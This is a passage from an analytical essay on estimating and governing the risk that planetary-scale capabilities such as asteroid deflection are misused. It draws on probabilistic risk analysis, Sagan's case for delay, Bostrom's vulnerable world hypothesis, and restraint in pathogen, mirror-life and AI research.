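Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the method. They argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether the event is an attack, a flood or an equipment failure. They accepted that terrorists adapt, and suggested adding tools such as game theory. On this view, the method can handle the guard example, because an analyst who expects the attacker to watch the building can use 90% for vulnerability.

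Brown and Cox answered that analysts often don't know what the attacker will find out. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect fully against one of them, cutting its toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting either toll to 200,000. If the attacker can check in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, protecting partly against both saves 576,000 lives on average. Protecting fully against B, which looks like the attacker's obvious choice, saves 540,000.

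A defender who knows that the attacker can investigate B can do this calculation, and in that case the example supports Ezell and colleagues. But if the defender doesn't know what the attacker can investigate, the chance of attack A is 0%, 30% or 40% depending on what that is, and the defender can't tell which. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have.

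They also criticised a forecasting system that Ezell had cited, a US military project that aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that very simple models could come close to that target, largely by predicting that each country would stay as it was. Those models missed every new conflict. Similarly, someone who predicted each year that no holder would misuse a planetary-scale capability could be right every year until the first misuse.

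The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable breakdown of risk, but it did not say that they should simply be multiplied. It also cited Cox's paper as a warning that misused tools can sometimes invalidate the results.

Most of these examples are about which target an attacker chooses, whereas Sagan and Ostro's argument is about whether anyone would attempt a global catastrophe. Rates can also stay steady in a large population even when individuals adapt. Burglars look for unguarded houses, yet insurers can price burglary because there are so many burglars and houses. With nine or ten holders, individual choices don't average out, so the objection is strongest when few people have the capability.

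### Which cases to count

Even without adaptation, an analyst has to decide which past cases resemble the one in question. Take Mao Zedong in 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test. He belongs to at least four classes:

- heads of state, who began genocides or politicides at a rate of 0.64% a year
- revolutionary leaders, whose rate was about 2% a year
- leaders of nuclear-armed states, who have not caused a global catastrophe in about 505 state-years
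- mass murderers with nuclear weapons, whose record of about 16 years is consistent with a rate of almost 20% a year

The first two rates are for mass killing by ordinary means and the last two are for nuclear catastrophe, so the analyst also has to choose which act to count.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well for car insurance, where a narrow class can still contain thousands of drivers, but the classes of rulers most relevant to Sagan's argument contain one or two people.

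Dividing a class can also reverse a comparison. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures for two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack A looks about four times as successful as attack B overall, but B is about twice as likely to work for both elite attackers and other attackers. A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A and drive attackers towards B.

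A technology's safety record could be misleading in the same way. It might be good only because carefully screened people have controlled the technology so far, and it would then be a poor guide to what would happen once others got hold of the technology.

Estimating the asteroid risk also requires choosing a reference class, but astronomers have a good reason to count only undiscovered asteroids, because they can calculate that the known ones will miss. We have no comparable theory for predicting which rulers are dangerous. Kim's finding that revolutionaries with an exclusionary ideology were more dangerous is a first step toward one, but the study includes only 18 killings begun by revolutionaries of any kind.

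The open reference class is a good reason to reject any single figure for *P*, but some figures are still more reasonable than others. An analyst can calculate the rate from each class supported by a serious argument and report the full range.

### Estimates that change the outcome

Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the list avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard, and so chooses the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank highest will never happen. But if the attacker has no idea what would work and copies the top of the list, any ranking turns out to be right, even a random one.

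Something like the second example has happened. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. An alarming estimate may therefore give someone the idea.

Deterrence can lower the risk of misuse. Brown and Cox note that revealing credible information about defences may persuade an attacker not to try, an effect with no equivalent for earthquakes. But this relies on the attacker wanting to succeed and survive. Sagan thought the threat of nuclear retaliation might have encouraged Hitler in 1945 rather than restrained him.

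Safeguards cause a further problem, because the way governments respond to a published estimate can make it wrong. Suppose a capability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misused this century without precautions and a 1 in 10,000 chance with them, and governments will take precautions only if the published estimate is above 1 in 2,000. If experts publish 1 in 1,000, governments act and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. If experts instead publish 1 in 10,000, governments do nothing and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

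The solution is to publish both estimates and state the condition each one assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked experts about human-caused epidemics with and without safeguards. Each conditional estimate can be compared with an asteroid impact rate, though having several makes the comparison harder.

The two risks aren't independent, because news about one can change the other. Sagan and Ostro expected surveys to find more than 30,000 asteroids at least 100 metres wide. They pointed out that thousands would pass closer than the Moon before one was found on a collision course. Frightened voters might then demand a deflection system that nobody needed, and somebody might misuse it, so Sagan called surveillance "a kind of booby trap". The catalogue of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes has since passed 43,000, but no government has built the standing force of nuclear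 missiles that Sagan feared.

### When the argument may be wrong

Someone who calculates a tiny probability may have made a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often much larger than the probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument for its probability is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that never overlap:

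*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*).

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

A safety report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of *X* if the report's argument is sound. (Here *P* means "the probability of", not the misuse rate, and the vertical bar means "given".)

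Suppose an argument is 99.9% likely to be sound and gives a risk of one in a million, and the risk is 1% if the argument is unsound. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the calculated risk, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The method needs a figure for how often arguments are unsound, and Ord and colleagues offer some rough evidence. Journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly slips in rounding or copying that would rarely change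 a conclusion.

High stakes don't prevent serious mistakes. In 1954 the weapons designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Sagan gave two more examples. A Soviet deputy minister had chosen Chernobyl as a particularly safe site and estimated that it would go 100,000 years before a disaster. NASA's contractors estimated that the shuttle would go 10,000 years without a catastrophic failure, and Challenger was lost a year later.

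The formula shows how much such an accident should reduce confidence in the estimate. Suppose someone was 99% confident in the Soviet figure and thought the yearly chance of an accident would be 1 in 100 if the figure was wrong. For that person, the chance that the figure was right and an accident would happen in the next year was about 1 in 100,000. The chance that the figure was wrong and an accident would happen was about 1 in 10,000. After the accident, that person should have been about 91% sure that the figure was wrong.

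Sagan (1989) explains in *Galileo* that the estimate of one shuttle loss in 10,000 years assumed the launch rate of the time. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, so the estimate amounts to one loss in about 90,000 flights. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights, so the estimate was too optimistic by a factor of more than 1,000.

Sagan chose these examples because they failed, and there is no list of reassuring estimates that held up. The examples also concern accidents rather than misuse.

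Sagan did accept some very small probabilities. His 1989 article was about Galileo, a probe that carried 50 pounds of plutonium to Jupiter and had to swing past the Earth on the way. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the chance of an accidental collision at 1 in 2 million. Sagan thought a collision might cause about a thousand cancer deaths over 50 years. He cited Chernobyl and Challenger in the same article, but he trusted this estimate because the laboratory had an excellent record of assessing risk and navigating between planets. He called the decision agonising and supported the launch. Galileo flew safely past the Earth in 1990 and 1992.

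People estimating misuse have no such record. One set of guesses about asteroid misuse, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplied out to 1 in 80 billion over 50 years. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is unsound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse if it is, the total is about one in a million, or 80,000 times the calculated figure. Both inputs are invented, but they would have to be implausibly small to keep the total near 1 in 80 billion.

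Physicists have faced the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create an Earth-destroying black hole. The physics may well imply that figure, but it can't be anyone's real credence in a disaster, because nobody can be that sure the physics contains no mistake.

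However, an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety analysis for an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps and overlooked the survivorship bias that also affects the record of human survival. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the error. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was about 2,000 times lower than the original. So *P*(*X* | not *A*) may be very small, and it is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

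One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the estimated risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that this is true of most estimates but not of extremely low ones, since almost any other value would be higher. By the same reasoning, anyone who is nearly certain that misuse will happen this century should be less certain after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

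Another objection is that using the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't help with a working planetary-scale capability, because it is designed to act on that scale and so provides a plausible mechanism.

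Independent evidence limits the damage from mistakes, and the asteroid estimates have a lot of it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that astronomers are badly wrong about how many kilometre-size asteroids they have found. The worst they could then face is roughly the long-run average of 1 in 6,000, which crater counts support separately. The total is

0.99 ÷ 120,000 + 0.01 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000,

hardly different from 1 in 120,000. Nothing like the crater record puts a ceiling on misuse.

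### Comparing ranges

These objections still allow a modest comparison. Each risk can be stated as a range, for the same severity of disaster and the same period, and the comparison should count as settled only if the ranges don't overlap.

The misuse ranges below are hypothetical. They all assume that each holder's misuse rate is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10,000 a year and that every attempt succeeds. They differ only in the number of holders.

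| Risk over the coming century | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Eruption on Toba's scale | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600 |
| Misuse with 1 to 10 holders | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 |
| Misuse with 10,000 to 100,000 holders | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |

With few holders, the range for misuse contains the ranges for both asteroids and eruptions, so misuse could be more or less likely than either. With many holders, the low end for misuse is 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times the high end for asteroids, so misuse is the larger risk. It could still be less likely than an eruption, because the high end for eruptions is 1 in 600.

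The ranges must also allow for the chance that the arguments behind them are mistaken. If the argument for the lowest figure had a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 1 in 10,000, the low end of the range for few holders would rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 900,000. That is still well below the asteroid figures.

Anyone who dislikes the result can widen one range until it overlaps the other. To prevent this, whoever makes the comparison should fix both ranges before seeing the result and give a reason for each end that is specific enough for a critic to challenge. The table gives no such reason for its figure of 1 in a billion. Using that figure for a real technology would require explaining why its holders are a thousand times less likely to misuse it than airline pilots are to crash their aircraft on purpose.

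The test can also be too strict. Researchers don't know how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, and a lower threshold would raise the chance of both a natural disaster and a successful attack. Suppose misuse were three times as likely as a natural impact at every threshold, and the natural risk were between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 50,000. The misuse risk would be between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 17,000. The ranges overlap, even though misuse is the larger risk at every threshold. When both risks depend on the same unknown, researchers should compare them separately at each value of it.

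More years without misuse would lower only the high end of the range for few holders, and far too slowly to settle the question. An attempt would raise the low end immediately. If one nuclear-armed leader had deliberately tried to cause a global catastrophe during the 505 state-years on record, the usual 95% lower limit on the chance of an attempt would be about 1 in 20,000 a year for each holder. At that rate, even a single holder would have a 1 in 200 chance of making an attempt within a century.

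## Whether such capabilities should be built

A government can decide whether to build a deflection system without knowing the exact chance of misuse. It only has to judge whether misuse is likely enough that the system would do more harm than good.

### The break-even chance of misuse

Let *N* be the chance of a natural catastrophe over some period, *A* the share of that risk the system would avert, and *M* the extra chance of misuse that comes from building it. If a natural catastrophe would kill *L*₁ people and misuse would kill *L*₂, building saves lives on average only if

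*N* × *A* × *L*₁ > *M* × *L*₂.

When the two losses are equal they cancel, and the break-even chance of misuse is *N* × *A*.

Newberry values asteroid surveys in much the same way, by multiplying the chance of an impact by the expected deaths and the share averted. An asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people. At the long-run rate of 1 in 5,000 per century, that averages 380,000 deaths per century. At 1 in 120,000, the estimate for the coming century, it is about 16,000. The share averted is the weakest input because nobody has ever averted an impact, so Newberry assumes only that early detection gives at least a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the damage.

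| Natural risk per century | Break-even if the system averts all of it | Half of it | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Coming century, 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |

Suppose ten holders each had such a system throughout the coming century, and it would avert half the risk of a natural impact. Building it would be worthwhile only if each holder's misuse rate were below 1 in 240 million a year. Aiming an asteroid is so hard that successful misuse might be that rare, but anyone who wants to build the system has to make that case.

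Asteroid surveys have already provided most of the benefit that a deflection system could offer this century. They cost about $600 million and lowered the estimated risk by 96%, without giving anyone the power to move an asteroid.

Newberry estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost about $75,000 per life saved, assuming people would avert every impact they found in advance. If they averted only 1 in 20, the rate Newberry uses for past surveys, the cost would be about $1.5 million per life saved, still well below the roughly $9 million at which governments often value a life.

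### Sagan's advice to wait

Sagan's answer to the deflection dilemma was to wait, because misuse could happen soon and a large impact probably won't. He wanted astronomers to find all the big asteroids and send probes to a few, but he didn't want anyone to change an asteroid's orbit until the danger of misuse was much lower. Engineers would then start with non-metallic asteroids under 100 metres and work up, perhaps moving small worlds around the Solar System by the twenty-second century. He wrote that "we can afford to wait", certainly for decades and probably for centuries.

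The first half of this plan has gone well. Sagan and Ostro cited an estimate that a survey could find more than 95% of kilometre-size asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. After roughly 30 years, the share found is close to that forecast, though the search has cost about twice as much as estimated.

Waiting greatly reduces the risk of misuse, because a society that waits builds the system only if it finds a threat. Suppose that building the system now and having it for a century carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse. If the society instead builds it only after finding a large asteroid on a collision course, and the chance of finding one is 1 in 120,000, the overall chance of misuse falls to 1 in 120 million.

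Waiting until after discovery to build a system would let through the impacts that only a ready-made system would stop. In the decision rule, *A* should therefore be the share of the risk that a ready-made system would avert minus the share that a late one would avert. If those shares are 90% and 70%, *A* is 20%, and the break-even chance of misuse falls to 1 in 600,000.

Known asteroids should leave plenty of time to build a defence. Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth* reports that Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues found none of the known kilometre-size asteroids likely to hit in the next thousand years. If the risk from undiscovered ones is 1 in 12 million a year, going 50 years without a defence against them adds a risk of about 1 in 240,000.

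The weaker half of the plan is the hope that institutions will improve. If the combined misuse rate of all holders were 1 in 100,000 a year today and halved every 50 years, it would take about 350 years to fall below 1 in 12 million. It is not clear that institutions have improved since 1994. The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than half, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly become nuclear powers.

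However, poor institutions would not make waiting disastrous. Once astronomers find an asteroid that will almost certainly hit, *N* is close to 1, and even a badly governed world should accept a 1 in 100 chance of misuse to stop the asteroid. The greater worry is that governments would build the system in a hurry, with few safeguards, and then keep it.

### Comets and late warnings

Sagan and Ostro expected decades of warning for asteroids but only a few months for comets from the outer Solar System. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give the example of a comet that the NEOWISE space telescope discovered in 2020, four months before it became visible to the naked eye. Nobody could develop a deflection system in that time.

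A ready-made system might not be enough either. If a spacecraft reached the comet a month before impact, shifting it by the Earth's radius would take

6,400 km ÷ 30 days = about 2.5 metres per second.

That is roughly 350 times the push an asteroid needs with ten years' notice, and more than the 1 metre per second at which Sagan and Ostro expected such bodies to break apart. A system this powerful would be far more useful to an attacker than one that relied on early warning. Sagan and Ostro judged that an adequate defence against comets would cost more than the world could afford and bring even less acceptable risks. They suggested placing detectors far from the Sun instead, once that became possible, to provide more notice.

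Governments could also have less time to respond to an asteroid than Sagan hoped. Byers and Boley note that an impact often becomes certain only weeks or months ahead, though a dedicated observing campaign can add years. Governments would then have to act before they knew whether the asteroid would hit. Drawing on a 2017 exercise, Melamed writes in *Planetary Defense* that an early mission is more likely to prove unnecessary, while a late one costs more and leaves less room for failure. If governments launched whenever the chance of impact reached 1%, about 99 missions in 100 would deflect asteroids that were going to miss, but would still give their operators practice at deflection.

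Development takes time too. The European company EADS Astrium designed a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid and slowly pulls it off course by gravity. It could deflect an asteroid up to 393 metres wide, but only if it launched twenty years before the collision. Ten years of development would raise the warning needed to thirty years. Melamed points out that no country keeps a rocket on alert for such a mission, and concludes that preparation should start before anyone finds a threat.

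### Tests that don't use nuclear explosives

Many planetary-defence specialists want to test deflection now, but without nuclear weapons. Recommendations to NASA on the National Space Society's website include testing new methods in space. The planetary scientists Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky call the nuclear option "no option at all" and list alternatives such as orbiting lasers that would vaporise part of an asteroid's surface to produce thrust.

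Packer, Kurr and Abelkop (2013), in *The Policy Trajectory of United States Asteroid Deflection Planning*, trace how official advice on nuclear deflection changed. In 2006 a NASA study found nuclear explosives 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives. In 2010 the National Research Council recommended them only as a last resort, and thought them unnecessary for asteroids under 500 metres. Packer and colleagues agree with the council, arguing that a nuclear blast is hard to control and could shatter the asteroid, leaving fragments that no gentler method could deflect. They also think a nuclear programme would discourage other countries from cooperating.

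The gentler methods' second advantage, which matters more here, is that testing spacecraft like DART adds almost nothing to the risk of a global catastrophe. Such a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by millimetres per second at most, while redirecting 1991 OA would take something like 100 metres per second. The tests also prepare for regional impacts, which are much more common. Sagan and Ostro said their analysis applied equally to non-nuclear methods but then set those methods aside, partly because they "cannot provide enough deflection". But a method too weak to deflect a large asteroid is also too weak to steer one toward Earth, so Sagan's advice to leave all orbits alone was stricter than his argument required.

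For kilometre-size asteroids found late, nuclear explosives may still be the only choice. Edward Teller wanted to test them. According to Morrison in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, Sagan and Teller agreed that a survey should come first. On the figures above, Sagan had the better case on testing. The warheads and rockets already exist, so waiting to combine them loses less time than it would if they had to be developed from scratch.

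Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, is more worried about the tests. He compares DART to the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in 1942, because the same basic technique could protect the Earth, supply mines in space or destroy cities. The comparison overstates how close DART is to a weapon. Fermi's reactor led to a bomb in three years with an enormous budget, and the step from DART to a usable asteroid weapon is far larger, although skill in navigation and aiming does carry over. Deudney's main proposal is that the leading spacefaring states conduct all such tests together, which would cost little and make a secret programme harder to disguise.

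### If the capability arrives anyway

The *M* in the decision rule is how much building the capability changes the risk of misuse. If other people will create the capability regardless, one country's decision not to build it removes only part of the risk. Asteroid mining would spread the skills needed to move large bodies, cheaper rockets make heavy payloads easier to launch for any purpose, and some gene-therapy research could help an attacker. If there is an 80% chance that such work will produce the capability as a by-product, refusing to build it on purpose removes at most a fifth of the risk.

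The argument that other countries will build the capability anyway is easy to overuse, because if they do, building it too brings less benefit. Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, so a tenth deflection system would add another holder who might misuse it but hardly any protection. A national programme may also prompt rivals to start their own, so one country's restraint may prevent more than its own share of the risk. Delay reduces the risk even if the capability is inevitable. If ten holders each had a misuse rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, they would have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe over a century, and starting ten years later would remove a tenth of that.

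A further problem is that when governments decide separately whether to build such capabilities, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that building is a mistake and that each of ten governments has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them builds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

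### Giving up some ambitions in space

Deudney would avoid the by-product problem by giving up the activities that would create it. In *Dark Skies* he argues against colonising Mars and the asteroids, and against building large settlements in space, for at least the next several centuries, though he doesn't oppose space programmes in general. Perkovich (2022) describes his alternative as Earth-centred and concerned with problems such as nuclear security. Deudney names it after Arthur C. Clarke and Sagan, and according to The New Atlantis it combines gradual demilitarisation with much closer international cooperation.

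A critic in The Space Review objects that *Dark Skies* never compares a future with space settlements to one without them. The critic thinks a future without them is much more dangerous, because a civilisation on several worlds could survive disasters that would destroy one confined to Earth. It is fair to ask for the comparison, since deciding whether to give something up requires considering the outcomes both with and without it. But settlements would do little for the 1.9 billion people whom a large impact might kill. They would protect against extinction, which is much rarer, but only once they could survive without supplies from Earth, and people could learn to move asteroids long before then.

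Sagan and Deudney both accepted that humans must leave Earth eventually. The dispute is about whether the settlements or the institutions to govern them should come first.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom generalised the problem in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. It says, roughly, that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some will want destruction. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

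Sagan's remedy was to hold a technology back until institutions were ready. Bostrom doubts that this can work for every technology, since researchers don't know in advance which discovery will be dangerous. He concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger policing and global governance, possibly including surveillance of everyone. He considers this a reason to strengthen both, though one that other considerations might outweigh, and he leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

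The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that surveillance, the proposed remedy, would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar objection. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that Bostrom's claim is qualified but still rejects it.

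The danger of tyranny should be added to the danger from individuals, because a ruler who can watch everyone is hard to remove or disobey. Suppose 10,000 private holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the capability each year, for a combined risk of about 1%. If surveillance prevented 99% of that risk but entrenched a ruler with a 0.1% annual chance of misuse, the total would fall from 1% to 0.11%. With only 100 private holders, it would rise from 0.01% to about 0.1%. On these invented figures, surveillance reduces the total risk only when a great many people hold the capability.

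### Safeguards between building and not building

| Safeguard | Mainly lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several keys | *E*, because no one person's decision is enough | One ruler may control all the keyholders |
| Shared control | *E* | May spread the know-how, or block a mission that the world needs |
| Open tracking | *P*, because attempts fail more often | Little use against fast or invisible attacks |
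| Defence first | *P* | May not stop the largest threats |
| Fewer holders | *E* | The remaining holders may be the dangerous ones |

Suppose two keyholders must agree, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of wanting to misuse the system. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both want to is 1 in 100 million a year. If the second would go along with the first half the time, the chance is 1 in 20,000. Requiring two keys therefore helps most when the keyholders answer to different governments.

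Founders Pledge suggests that only international consortia should deflect asteroids, if donors want to address the danger at all. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro thought limiting the technology to the United Nations was "wildly unrealistic at present". The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reports US concern that partners might misuse technology the country shared with them. A consortium could therefore reduce the number of parties that hold the technology now and increase it later.

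Shared control can also hinder defence against a real threat. Byers and Boley point out that countries haven't agreed who would assess a threat or decide how to respond, and that any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a decision there. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of blocking a necessary mission, it would go ahead only 77% of the time, which would lower *A* by almost a quarter.

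Open tracking works well for asteroids because an attack with one would take months or years. Founders Pledge proposes that countries share the exact path of every deflection so others can check it. Publishing the path would not deter someone who didn't care about being blamed, but it would give other governments time to respond.

Putting defence first means starting with protection that nobody can turn into a weapon, such as telescopes and food reserves. Stored food wouldn't prevent an asteroid or comet impact, but it would help people survive one. It would also help them survive a volcanic eruption on Toba's scale, which a deflection system couldn't prevent. The *M* of food reserves is practically zero, so even a small benefit passes the test.

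Cutting the number of holders from ten to two lowers the risk by 80% if all ten are equally dangerous. But it doesn't lower the risk at all if one of the remaining two is the only holder who would ever act, and removing rivals could even make that holder more willing to act.

### Where people have tried restraint

In 2011, two research teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it ended that pause when it introduced a new review process. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. The government pauses applied mainly to researchers with US public funding, so laboratories elsewhere could continue.

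Supporters of the research say it helps the world prepare for natural pandemics, which gives it a much larger *N* than asteroid deflection. Superforecasters estimate a 1% chance that a natural pathogen kills over 10% of humanity by 2100. If the research averted 1 in 100 of those catastrophes, the break-even risk from accidents and misuse combined would be 1 in 10,000. Critics doubt that it averts even 1 in 100.

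The case for restraint is simpler with mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. The bacteria would also not prevent any natural catastrophe. The scientists still supported work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, though some of that work could bring researchers closer to making the bacteria.

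Restraint is harder to agree on when a capability already exists and is valuable, as with AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed letting the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Slower progress would allow more time to test whether a model lets many more people cause mass death. Rules that only the largest companies could meet would leave the technology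 in fewer hands, which lowers *E* but gives each remaining company more power.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Broken encryption would not by itself kill a large share of humanity, but anyone who learns of such a weakness can easily pass it on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy will work only for a limited time, and its value depends on how quickly defenders replace the vulnerable systems.
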